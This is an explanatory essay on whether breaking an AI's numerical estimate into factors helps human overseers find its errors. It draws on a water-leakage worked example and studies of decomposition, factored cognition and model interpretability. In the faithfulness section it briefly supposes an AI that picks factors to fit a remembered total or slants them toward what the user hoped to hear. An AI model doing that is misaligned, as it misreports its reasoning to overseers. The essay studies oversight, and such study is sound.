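# Does breaking an AI's estimate into factors make it easier for people to audit?

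## What a broken-down estimate is, and what it means to audit one

Decomposition is a way of estimating a quantity that is hard to measure or look up. The estimator splits the quantity into parts, called factors, estimates each one, and combines the estimates by a stated rule, usually multiplication or addition. Physics teachers set students exercises of this kind, called Fermi problems after Enrico Fermi, who was known for getting good answers from almost no data. Cost engineers and risk analysts use much the same method with better data. A holistic estimate, by contrast, gives a single number for the whole, with no parts shown.

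Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can answer in either form. An audit here means a person's attempt to find out whether an estimate is wrong, where, and by how much. A list of factors should make that easier, if only because there is more to check, but how much easier depends on what is wrong with the estimate.

### Four ways for one line of arithmetic to be wrong

Suppose an official in an English city of 600,000 people asks an AI how much drinking water the city loses to leaks in a year. The AI might answer "6.6 billion litres". Or it might answer with a line of working:

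600,000 people × 150 litres per person per day × 20% lost × 365 days = 6.57 billion litres

If we planted an arithmetic error in the second answer, so that the total was 7.56 billion, anyone with a calculator could find it by redoing the calculation, without knowing anything about water.

A wrong input is harder to catch. If the 20% for leakage is changed to 30% and the total is recalculated to match, the arithmetic is still correct, so recomputing it won't reveal the error. The checker has to look the figure up. The Environment Agency's annual analysis of the industry, *Water resources 2024 to 2025* (2025), puts leakage at 18.8% of the water that companies in England feed into their networks. The company with the highest rate, Thames Water, loses 22.5%, so 30% is too high for any of them.

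The other two faults were in the line from the start. One is a missing factor. The figure of 150 litres is reasonable for a person at home, since the English average is 136.5 and company averages run from about 120 to 160. But factories, shops, schools and hospitals also use water, about a third as much as households do, and the pipes that serve them also leak. Every number in the line is roughly right, so looking the numbers up won't reveal the omission, and the checker has to know the subject well enough to notice it.

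The last fault is a wrong rule of combination. The Agency's leakage percentage is a share of the water that goes into the pipes, but the line multiplies it by the water that comes out of the taps. If a fifth of the supply leaks away, customers receive the other four fifths, so the leak equals a quarter of what they use and the multiplier should be 0.25. Looking up the two inputs would again show that both are correct, so only someone who asks "20% of what?" will catch the problem. Missing factors and wrong rules together make up the structural errors, meaning mistakes in which factors go in or how they combine, rather than in the value of a factor.

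The boundary between these kinds of fault is not sharp. If the AI had labelled its 150 litres "all water put into supply, per person", the structure of the line would have been sound and the fault would have been a wrong input, since the English figure for that quantity is 229.2 litres. The number and the total would have been the same, but a lookup would have found the mistake. How easily people can check a breakdown therefore depends a good deal on its labels, which they tend to skim to get to the numbers.

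### What a checker can do with the bare number

Someone who has only "6.6 billion litres" can still check it. Dividing by the population and by 365 gives 30 litres leaked per person per day. *Water resources 2024 to 2025* has company figures ranging from 26 litres at Essex & Suffolk Water to 54 at Thames Water, with an average of 43, so 30 is low but believable. The same check would catch a misplaced decimal point, because 65.7 billion litres a year would mean 300 litres leaking per person per day, more than the companies supply for all purposes.

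The trouble is that the test is coarse, as a few versions of the estimate show.

| Version of the estimate | Billion litres a year | Litres lost per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Original line | 6.57 | 30 |
| Arithmetic slip (digits swapped in the total) | 7.56 | 35 |
| Wrong input (30% in place of 20%) | 9.86 | 45 |
| Original line, with non-household use restored | 8.76 | 40 |
| Original line, with non-household use restored and the rule corrected | 10.95 | 50 |
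| City at the English average | 9.4 | 43 |

Every row falls between 26 and 54 litres, so all of them pass a comparison with known totals. The version with the wrong input has a false leakage rate, but its total is within 5% of the English average because the inflated rate happens to make up for the water the line left out. An official who judged these estimates by their totals would prefer this version, even though it contains an extra mistake.

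### Looking a factor up leads to another estimate

Looking up an input can lead to another estimate rather than a measurement. The 18.8% leakage figure that settled the question of the wrong input is itself a broken-down estimate. Ofwat's *Leakage Reporting Methodology* (2026), a consultation by the water regulator for England and Wales, explains that nobody can measure leakage directly. Companies add up the water they put into the network and subtract the water they delivered. Since many homes have no meter, the companies estimate those homes' use by extrapolating from samples. They also estimate leakage from the flow into small districts at night, when few people are running taps, and a statistical procedure reconciles the two results.

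That decomposition works by subtraction, so an error in the factor with the weakest evidence can cause a larger percentage error in the result. According to the Agency's figures, companies in England supply 13,946 million litres a day, of which unmetered households use about 3,740 million and leaks account for 2,617 million. If unmetered use is overstated by 10% and the other inputs stay the same, the leakage figure drops by 374 million litres a day, or 14%.

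Welsh Water made this kind of error in its leakage figures. It announced that leakage for 2021–22 had been 240.3 million litres a day, not the 157.4 million it had reported (Welsh Water, 2023). In the same statement it cut its figure for household use per person from 174.7 litres a day to 154.8, and described the two measures as "inherently linked". Water counted as customer use isn't counted as leakage, so an error can overstate one and understate the other while the total still balances. Checking only the total won't reveal it. Comparing use per person across companies is a better check. By Welsh Water's own account, the figure ranged from 131.5 to 160.3 litres a day among companies in England and Wales, so its old figure of 174.7 was higher than all of them. The company first noticed the problem itself, through data checks required by the regulator's rules. Ofwat concluded that the misreporting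 had gone on for five years and that the company had misled its customers.

### How errors in the factors combine

When an estimate multiplies its factors, the errors are easiest to follow in logarithms, since multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logs. For a quantity Q built from three factors A, B and C:

log Q = log A + log B + log C

Var(log Q) = Var(log A) + Var(log B) + Var(log C) + 2 × [Cov(log A, log B) + Cov(log A, log C) + Cov(log B, log C)]

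Var is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how far an estimate typically strays. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the errors in two factors tend to go in the same direction, negative when they tend to go in opposite directions, and zero when they have no linear relationship.

If an estimate has three factors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 in log10, each factor is typically off by a factor of about 1.26 (10^0.1). If the errors are independent, the covariances are zero, so the variance of the total is 0.03 and its standard deviation is 0.17. The total is then typically off by a factor of about 1.5. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviations add to 0.3, and the total is typically off by a factor of 2.0. The gap is wider with nine such factors, when the typical error is a factor of 2.0 if the errors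 are independent and nearly 8 if they are perfectly correlated.

The hope that overestimates and underestimates will largely cancel depends entirely on those covariance terms being small. They may not be, because one estimator supplies all the factors, perhaps from one source or with one picture of the situation in mind. For example, an AI that treats the city as old and badly run may overestimate both its water use and its leakage rate. Examining any single factor would not reveal that the errors are correlated.

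An estimate can also be slanted, meaning that someone deliberately chooses its parts to push the total in the direction they want. If they raise three factors by 10% each, the total rises by 33%, yet each factor may still be well within the range a reasonable checker would allow.

The formula also doesn't cover a factor that nobody wrote down, so an error bar that the AI computed from its listed factors would not include the error from leaving one out. For example, leaving out non-household water use divides the estimate of supply by about 1.33 (0.12 in log10), which is more than the typical error of any one factor in the calculation above.

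The formula does help a checker decide where to spend time. In the leak estimate, the number of days is exact and a census gives the population fairly accurately. Nearly all the variance comes from the 150 litres and the 20%, so time spent checking the population figure would be wasted.

### What counts as a good audit

Judging an audit takes more than one measure, because a checker who marks every item as faulty will catch every fault. The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the checker marks as faulty. A false alarm is a sound item marked as faulty. It also matters whether the checker can say where the fault lies and how long the audit takes.

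Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used similar measures in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave students AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems, most with an error planted to see whether the students would find it. They recorded whether each student's verdict was right, whether the student named the faulty step, and how many seconds the student took. Most of the nine types of error correspond roughly to the kinds of fault in the leak estimate. Calculation and counting errors are arithmetic slips, a value misread from the problem is a wrong input, a missing step resembles a missing factor, and a wrong operator or a confused formula is a wrong rule of combination.

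Each student saw nine faulty solutions and one correct one. This mix helps show which errors people miss, but it reveals little about how often they flag correct work as wrong. A student who marked every solution wrong without reading any would have been right about nine of the ten, which is better than the average for any group in the study. Students were therefore also asked to identify the faulty step, because marking everything wrong wouldn't help them find it.

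The share of estimates that are faulty matters outside the laboratory too. Suppose an office receives 1,000 AI estimates, of which 50 are faulty, and its checkers have a detection rate of 80% but also flag 20% of the sound estimates. They will catch 40 faulty estimates and flag 190 sound ones. Fewer than one flag in five will be right, and the office may well stop acting on flags. If a breakdown raises the detection rate but also gives checkers more minor points to object to, it could leave the office worse off. A breakdown that doubles the time needed to check each estimate also halves the number that checkers can review in the same hours.

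### Why overseers want the parts

An overseer, the person responsible for checking an AI's output, often cannot check a whole estimate. Someone who could redo a cost estimate or a risk assessment from scratch in the time available would hardly need the AI's version. Breaking the estimate into parts lets the overseer test at least some of them and choose the ones that matter most.

Many language models already write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, but it can be far too long to audit easily. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing errors in such reasoning, describes a mathematics undergraduate with little knowledge of AI who used the tool to examine a 97-step answer to one question. She filtered the steps by type to see which types had the most errors, and after some exploring focused on the steps for planning,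 results and the answer. The tool marked the final answer as contaminated by earlier mistakes. A decomposed estimate is much shorter, because it contains only a handful of factors and a rule for combining them, and leaves out the false starts. But it is also a summary that the AI composed, which has its own risks.

A more ambitious proposal breaks up the thinking as well as the number. Factored cognition means dividing a large piece of thinking into many small tasks, with each worker seeing only a little of the whole. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, the research organisation that developed the idea, introduces it with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a hard question but can hand out up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of which might also have 100 assistants. For AI, Ought contrasts "process-based" systems, in which people supervise the individual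 steps of reasoning, with "outcome-based" ones, in which they supervise only final results. The two forms of the leak estimate illustrate that contrast. They also show a weakness of factored cognition, since a worker who sees only "20% lost" and another who sees only "150 litres" would each approve a number that looks sound, when the fault is in how the two numbers fit together.

### Auditable, faithful, accurate

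An estimate is auditable if a person can find its errors, faithful if the stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, and accurate if the answer is close to the true value. These properties are easy to confuse, but an estimate can have any one of them without the others.

Faithfulness, or whether the AI really got its estimate from the factors it shows, is the least visible. The AI may have reached 6.57 billion litres by multiplying four numbers, or it may have half-remembered a total for a similar city and then picked factors that multiply to it. The printed line would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes experiments on the model itself, not recomputing the product or looking up the factors. Readers' impressions are not much of a guide either. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) compared people's understanding of such texts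 with a causal analysis of the steps and found that people misunderstood them.

Faithfulness may not matter much for judging this one total. The line is an argument whose soundness depends on its factors, however the AI produced it, and leaving out the missing businesses is an error either way. Faithfulness matters more when the overseer wants to predict how the same AI will answer about the next city, or suspects that something not on the list drove the number, such as a lean towards what the official hoped to hear. In that case, correcting the factors fixes the document but doesn't address what drove the number.

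People most often measure accuracy, partly because it needs only the total and a reference answer. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, tested language models on Fermi problems with a score that gives 1 for an exact match and subtracts a third for each factor of ten between the answer and the reference. Measured against a city at the English average, the original leak estimate scores 0.95, which is nearly perfect because the scale is meant for rough estimates. Yet the estimate leaves out businesses, applies its percentage to the wrong quantity of water and comes out 30% low. The bare answer "6.6 billion litres" gets the same score. Such a score can be used to test whether splitting a question into factors brings the total closer to the truth, which psychologists have tested on people, but it doesn't measure whether anyone could find the mistakes.

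## Do people estimate better when they break the question down?

Researchers have tested this since the 1970s. They nearly always choose a quantity with a known value, ask some people to estimate it directly and others to estimate its factors, then combine the factor estimates and see which answers are closer to the true value. The result depends heavily on the quantity and on whether its factors are easier to estimate than the total.

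Early results were encouraging. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, put up to five questions to 151 students at the Wharton School, a business school in Philadelphia. The easiest was how many families lived in the United States. The hardest was how many postcards high-school students had sent to a local radio contest with the words "Carefree Sugarless Gum" handwritten on them. About half the students estimated each answer directly. The others filled in a breakdown prepared by people who did not yet know the answers. For the postcards, they estimated the population of metropolitan Philadelphia, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those who took part, and the average number of cards per participant.

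The score, which later studies call the error ratio, was the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. If the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both score 5, and a perfect estimate scores 1.

The students took the test in three groups, which gave 13 comparisons. Breaking the question down did worse in one comparison and significantly better in nine. It was especially good at preventing very large errors. When students estimated how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from a breakdown. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because each median comes from only about 25 students. For direct answers to the tobacco question, the median error ratio was 103 in one group, 18 in another and 9 in the third.

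The postcard question shows the limits of breaking an estimate down. In one group, the breakdown cut the median error ratio from 831 to 148, a large improvement that still left the answer far off. The true figure was 66.5 million, and a ratio of 831 corresponds to a guess of about 80,000. Students could make a fair guess at the population and the share in high school, so all the difficulty was in the last factor. Even if 300,000 students had entered, each would have had to write more than 200 cards.

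The researchers supplied the breakdown in all these comparisons. Armstrong and colleagues also ran a small test in which 11 students devised their own breakdowns and 11 used a ready-made one. The students who devised their own did worse on both questions, though the differences were not significant.

### Ten questions with answers in an almanac

By the early 1990s, decomposition was considered a widely useful method with little risk. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that it helped only with very large numbers that people were unsure about. They recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates on 10 problems. They randomly assigned people to get either whole questions or ready-made breakdowns, and people with breakdowns answered half as many problems because each took longer. For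 each problem, the researchers averaged the error ratios with a geometric mean to keep a few absurd guesses from dominating the result.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, whole question | Error ratio, breakdown | Effect of the breakdown on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | divided by 1.3 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | multiplied by 1.1 |
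| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | multiplied by 9.6 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | multiplied by 1.9 |
| Area, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | divided by 20 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | multiplied by 1.4 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | divided by 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | divided by 50 |
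| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | divided by 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown per year, world | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | divided by 6.6 |

Breaking the question down improved estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. The typical gain on the large quantities was three- or fourfold, calculated by dividing one error ratio by the other for each problem, as in the last column. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement in accuracy because they subtracted the ratios instead and took the median of the differences, 19.78. This overstates the gain, since a fall from 34 to 14 is also a difference of 20 but an improvement of less than two and a half times. Dividing the ratios also gives a smaller figure for the harm to the small quantities. Those estimates typically got worse by a factor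 of about one and a half, compared with the 458% that MacGregor and Armstrong report.

The results for individual questions are also more mixed than the overall pattern. Among the large quantities, only the gains for area, car accidents and wheat were statistically significant. Among the small ones, estimates got significantly worse for the immigrant question and significantly better for the coin question, so much of the evidence that breaking a question down does harm comes from the immigrant question.

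It is also unclear what counts as a large number. MacGregor and Armstrong first drew the line at more than seven digits, then moved it to seven or more after reviewing older data. The number of digits also depends on the unit, a problem they concede they had no answer to. The area of the United States has seven digits in square miles and ten in acres. Digit count is probably a proxy for something else, such as whether people have any feel for the quantity. The older data do fit the pattern. In a 1988 study by MacGregor and two colleagues, breakdowns cut the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 on six large quantities that people disagreed about, and raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 on five smaller ones that they largely agreed about.

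### Why the immigrants went wrong

MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for a breakdown to help. The total should be hard to estimate directly. People's errors on the factors should be smaller, in relative terms, than their errors on the total. And the errors in different factors should not be strongly positively correlated. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later handbook chapter, adds that correlated errors are especially a problem when the factors are multiplied together.

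The wheat problem met all three. When people guessed the total directly, the highest answer in the middle half was about 2,000 times the lowest. With the breakdown, it was about 8 times the lowest.

The question about immigrants did not meet the conditions under which a breakdown helps. When people were asked for the total directly, the middle half of answers ran from about 2,000 to 20,000. That range includes the true figure of 2,800, so a breakdown had little error to correct. With the breakdown, the middle half ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. People disagreed about each factor as much as the people asked directly had disagreed about the total, and their errors on the factors were not independent.

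The breakdown also required people to estimate the US population, which was about 250 million. The other factors had to bring that down to 2,800, or about one person in 90,000. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate very small numbers much as they underestimate very large ones, and this breakdown required tiny fractions that a direct guess avoided. The breakdown for bank failures also used the population and also made the answers worse.

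People could not have predicted that this breakdown was a bad idea from how little they felt they knew. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who answered the questions without a breakdown rated their knowledge of Argentine immigration at 2.15 and of world wheat at 2.24. Despite these nearly identical ratings, breaking the question down made one answer much worse and the other much better.

MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend trying important questions on a small sample first. If people's direct answers agree with each other more closely than their factor estimates and recombined totals do, the forecaster should use the direct answers. This test doesn't require knowing the true answer, but it can reject a breakdown that helps. In their own data on car accidents, the direct answers agreed more closely but were far too low. The middle half lay between 100,000 and 1.5 million, while the true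 figure was 24.1 million. The rule would have rejected the breakdown that improved accuracy more than any other.

In statistical forecasting, the conditions have better predicted when splitting helps. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split up 12 annual series, including car accidents, airline revenues and cigarette production. Splitting more than halved the forecast error in the nine series that wholly or partly met their conditions, and made little difference in the other three.

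### Better totals, same overconfidence

Breaking a question down can prevent a huge error without making the answer precise. In the 1994 experiment, breakdowns made people slightly less confident but no more likely to get within 10% of the truth. People who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, and 10.9% were. People with breakdowns expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were.

Work schedules are a more practical test because people often build them by adding up the parts. Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, had advanced programming students estimate how long they would need for whole projects and for their subtasks. The students gave a spread of possible times as well as a best guess. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of those spreads, where only about 2% should have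 fallen. Breaking the project into subtasks did not fix this, and neither did training in estimation or rewording the questions. A procedure that pushed students to set generous upper and lower limits on what was plausible did help.

Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) found the same problem with a looser method in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*. They asked 285 people to estimate facts about animals, such as lifespan and brain weight, and to give a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Some participants then made a second estimate by thinking of two similar animals they knew more about. Averaging their two estimates reduced the typical error by 3 or 4%, and by about 1% or less without the most extreme fifth of participants at each end. The ranges contained the true value only about a third of the time for both the first and second estimates.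 So a range beside each factor doesn't show that the estimator knows how uncertain the factor is.

### Groups that break the question down together

The people in the experiments above worked alone. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with volunteers in Argentina who met in text chatrooms in groups of four. Each person first answered eight questions alone. The group then discussed four of them and tried to agree on a number for each.

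In the first study, 500 people worked in groups that could reach agreement however they liked. Trained raters read the conversations and scored how far each group had broken the question into parts. Higher scores were weakly correlated with lower error (r = −0.20), accounting for about 4% of the variation in error. This correlation doesn't establish that breaking the question down caused the improvement, but the researchers did rule out two other explanations. The groups that relied on breakdowns had not started with better individual guesses, and longer conversations were not significantly more accurate.

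The second study tested whether breaking a problem down causes better estimates, using 240 people in 60 groups. Half the groups got short video instructions to divide the problem into smaller estimates, and the other half got video instructions to share their initial guesses and combine them. The groups told to break the problem down had lower error (p = 0.039). The effect size was 0.26, so the two averages differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors followed a bell curve, a conversation from the breakdown groups would have a lower error than one from the other groups about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect size runs from −0.09 to 0.61, which includes zero.

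Even that result calls for some caution. The comparison counts 129 conversations as independent, although many came from the same four people. The study also had no groups without instructions, so part of the difference might arise because telling people to pool their guesses made their estimates worse. Breaking the question down probably helped these groups a little.

In the third study, all 160 participants received the breakdown instruction, but half worked alone. People who worked in groups gave more accurate individual final answers. The effect size was again 0.26, but this time the confidence interval (0.07 to 0.44) excluded zero. They also improved more from their first guesses, with an effect size of 0.58 (0.39 to 0.78).

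Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suggest that group members caught each other's bad intermediate values. Phrases such as "too much" and "better" appeared more often in group chats than in solo notes, and were associated with lower error afterwards. But people working alone have less reason to write such phrases, and in the second study they were about as common in groups that pooled guesses as in groups that used breakdowns. Mutual correction may explain why breaking the question down helped groups more than individuals, but it does not explain why it worked better than pooling guesses.

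In one of the published conversations, a group made its estimate worse by correcting one of the factors. The group was estimating the number of steps inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires. They compared it to a building of 20 floors, allowed 10 steps per floor and got 200, close to the true number of 206. Someone objected that 15 steps per floor was more realistic, which made 300. Someone else felt that 300 was too many, and they settled on 250. Fifteen steps may well have been the better figure for an ordinary building, in which case a second error, perhaps in the number of floors, had been cancelling the first. In a second published conversation, a group that only pooled its guesses also ended at 250.

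The questions also differed from those where breakdowns had worked well in 1994. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues list answers from 7, for the kilograms of ice cream an Argentine eats in a year, to 10,800, for the length in metres of a Buenos Aires underground line. Even the answer for the population of South America was small, because the question asked for it in millions. By the 1994 standard, breakdowns offer little for quantities like these. But the Argentine groups wrote their own breakdowns and could abandon one that was going badly, while the people in Oregon had to fill in the ones they were given.

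### Adopted on faith, or for the audit trail

The evidence is too mixed to explain why decomposition became so popular. *Judgmental forecasting* (Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 25 years of research on forecasts that depend on human judgement and found surprisingly little on whether decomposition worked. Only a few studies had compared it with a control group that made each forecast as a whole. Those the review describes favoured decomposition. For instance, forecasters did better when they estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately, or when they judged the effects of several special events one at a time. Many other proposals rested on "an act of faith", in the review's words, or on the fact that a breakdown leaves an audit trail and so gives the forecaster a rationale to defend.

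The review also repeats a warning that breaking a question down can reduce accuracy, because the separate judgements are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or because making so many of them tires people out. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, an online essay that quotes the passage at length, adds that forecasts of this sort are a poor guide to the different practice of multiplying the probabilities of several steps to estimate how likely an event is.

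The most important benefit for an overseer is the audit trail, but a rationale that helps a forecaster defend an estimate may not help anyone else notice that the estimate is wrong.

### The 66.5 billion postcards

A misprint in this literature accidentally tested whether readers would notice a wrong number. The 1975 paper originally gave the number of postcards in the radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. In a footnote nearly twenty years later, MacGregor and Armstrong admitted that the mistake had got past proofreading and that other papers had since cited the number without anyone questioning it. They offered it as an example of how hard it is to think about extreme numbers.

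The misprint is also an example of readers not using a breakdown that was in front of them. The same paper contained the four-part question about the contest, which began with the population of metropolitan Philadelphia. That was about five million at the time, so a single division would have exposed the mistake: 66.5 billion cards would have meant more than 13,000 per resident. We don't know how many readers noticed and said nothing, so we can't calculate a detection rate, but the researchers who copied the number into their own papers presumably cared whether it was right.

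None of the experiments had participants audit someone else's estimate. In the 1975 and 1994 experiments, participants filled in blank factors, and the researchers compared the resulting totals with the known answers. The Argentine groups challenged each other's figures, but they were working out their own answers. The researchers didn't plant errors for them to find or count the bad factors they accepted.

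A breakdown can make an estimate easier to check but less accurate. Breaking down the immigrants question made the typical error nearly ten times worse, but it also produced a figure for the US population that anyone with an almanac could correct. The median guess for the population was off by a factor of about two, so correcting it would at best have roughly halved the 47-fold error. A checker would still have had to notice that the other factors were far too large.

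## The apartment-price experiments: when visible workings hid a mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people catch a bad estimate more easily when they can see its workings. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a computer model. The researchers varied how much of the model people could see and kept nearly everything else the same, including the apartments and the model's predictions.

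The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. That makes it a decomposition by addition. The simpler version used two features:

Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One group saw these weights, while another learned which features the model used but not how it combined them. Two more groups got a model with eight features, adding ones such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. One of these groups saw the weights and the other didn't. A fifth group had no model. All five groups saw all eight features of every apartment.

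The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They practised on ten apartments, seeing the true price after each, and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten of the twelve were ordinary apartments, with these results:

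| What people saw | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average gap between their estimate and the model's | Average error in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
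| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, presumably because few of them would add up eight terms in their heads.

Understanding the model didn't lead people to use it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference. The two-feature model's average error on these ten apartments was about $178,000, so anyone who copied its predictions would have had a smaller error than the average in every group.

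### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. The two extra bathrooms account for $700,000 of that.

The arithmetic is correct, and the weights work reasonably well for ordinary apartments. But the formula has a structural error, because it adds the full $350,000 for a third bathroom even when there is only one bedroom. Someone who looked at the formula and then at the apartment might well notice this, and the researchers expected visible weights to help people do so.

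Showing people the weights had the opposite effect. Those who could see them stayed closer to the model's prediction (p = 0.003). The groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The difference was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation going by the published test statistics. In a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth to match typical American ones, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation.

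The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price, and they had to assume that lower estimates were better. That assumption is probably right, but prices in the neighbourhood vary a lot. An ordinary one-bedroom apartment of 788 square feet in the same data sold for $1.17 million.

The other odd apartment was a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. In both experiments, people who saw the model's weights made larger errors on the price than people who saw only the prediction, although they didn't stay significantly closer to that prediction. People with no model did better than people with one.

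### Too much to look at

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is information overload, in which the weights and sums on the screen distract people from the apartment itself, so they overlook the three bathrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People's guesses at the model's prediction were still on the screen when they gave their final estimates. Those who knew the two-feature formula guessed more accurately, so when the model overpriced an apartment, their anchor was higher.

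In the third experiment, 1,000 new people estimated all twelve prices before seeing the model, then saw it and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model on either odd apartment. Making their own estimate first may have forced them to look at the apartment properly. However, the researchers had also removed the step of guessing the model's prediction and shortened the practice. No group in this experiment saw the model before estimating, so the evidence for estimating first comes from comparing different experiments.

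The fourth experiment, with 800 people, is a better test of overload. It used only the two-feature model and dropped the guessing step, which removed that anchor. Half the participants saw a warning on two invented apartments. The warning, shown in an earlier version of the paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, was a red message that pointed out an "unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked people to take it into account.

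| | Three bathrooms, 726 square feet | Three bathrooms, 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Average estimate, weights visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Average estimate, weights hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Average estimate, weights visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Average estimate, weights hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

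Without the warning, people who saw the weights took about $70,000 off the model's price for the larger apartment, and people who didn't took off about $180,000. With the warning, both groups took off about $230,000, so the warning led to a larger correction than hiding the weights did. For the smaller apartment, the two groups still differed by $50,000 with the warning, but the difference was not statistically significant.

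This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. The warning told people to adjust their estimates as well as what to notice, so it might have worked even on people who had already seen the third bathroom and didn't think it mattered. Overload also suggests that people should miss a mistake more often with eight visible weights than with two, yet the number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the model. Another possibility is that a visible sum is persuasive. Someone who can see how the model reached $1.5 million may feel less entitled to reject it. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't record where people looked or ask them to think aloud.

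### Pricing an apartment is not auditing a formula

The participants were in a different position from an overseer checking an AI's estimate. They were members of the public, paid a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50 to name a price, and nobody asked them to look for mistakes. The experiments also measured how far people's prices were from the model's on average, which doesn't tell us how many people noticed anything wrong.

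Visible weights can help someone who is looking for flaws in a model. The researchers designed the odd apartments by examining the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they point out that access to a model's workings makes this kind of analysis easier. But seeing the formula made it harder for participants to correct the mistake.

The participants had also seen the same weights on twenty apartments before the first odd one appeared, and may have stopped examining the weights. If an AI writes a new breakdown for each question, the checker has less chance to get used to it, but also can't learn from experience where the breakdown tends to go wrong.

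The biggest difference is that the mistake in the apartment experiments came from an unusual input. Each weight was reasonable for ordinary apartments, so people had to look at the apartment itself while the formula distracted them. If an AI's leak estimate uses 30% for leakage where the right figure is about 20%, the mistake is in one of the factors a checker would study. The apartment result applies better to a case the usual factors don't fit, such as a seaside town whose population triples in summer. Every factor might look normal, and the checker would have to stop reading the breakdown and think about the town.

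### What happened when an AI showed its steps

None of the later studies described here repeats the apartment experiments exactly, but one found a similar harm with an AI that splits up its task. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people judged whether ten claims were true. The AI divided each claim into smaller facts, checked each against documents, and combined the answers. It got three of the ten claims wrong. Everyone gave a verdict before seeing the AI's advice and could change it afterwards.

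Some people saw only the AI's final answer, and others also saw its steps. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the steps were worse at sticking to a correct first verdict, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.73 for those who saw only the answer. The published results for the three claims the AI got wrong average to 34% correct without the steps and 24% with them. Both groups had committed to an answer first, so doing that was not enough to prevent the harm.

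A third group worked through the same steps themselves. Their score was 0.65, and they were right about 34% of the claims the AI got wrong, the same as people who never saw the steps. But they did worse when the AI was right, at 80% compared with 86%, because they rejected more good advice. A fourth group also had to rate how useful each document was. They reported the heaviest mental load and had the lowest overall accuracy, 62%, compared with 71% for people who saw only the answer. Asking people to do more checking doesn't always help them check better, at least when they have limited time and patience.

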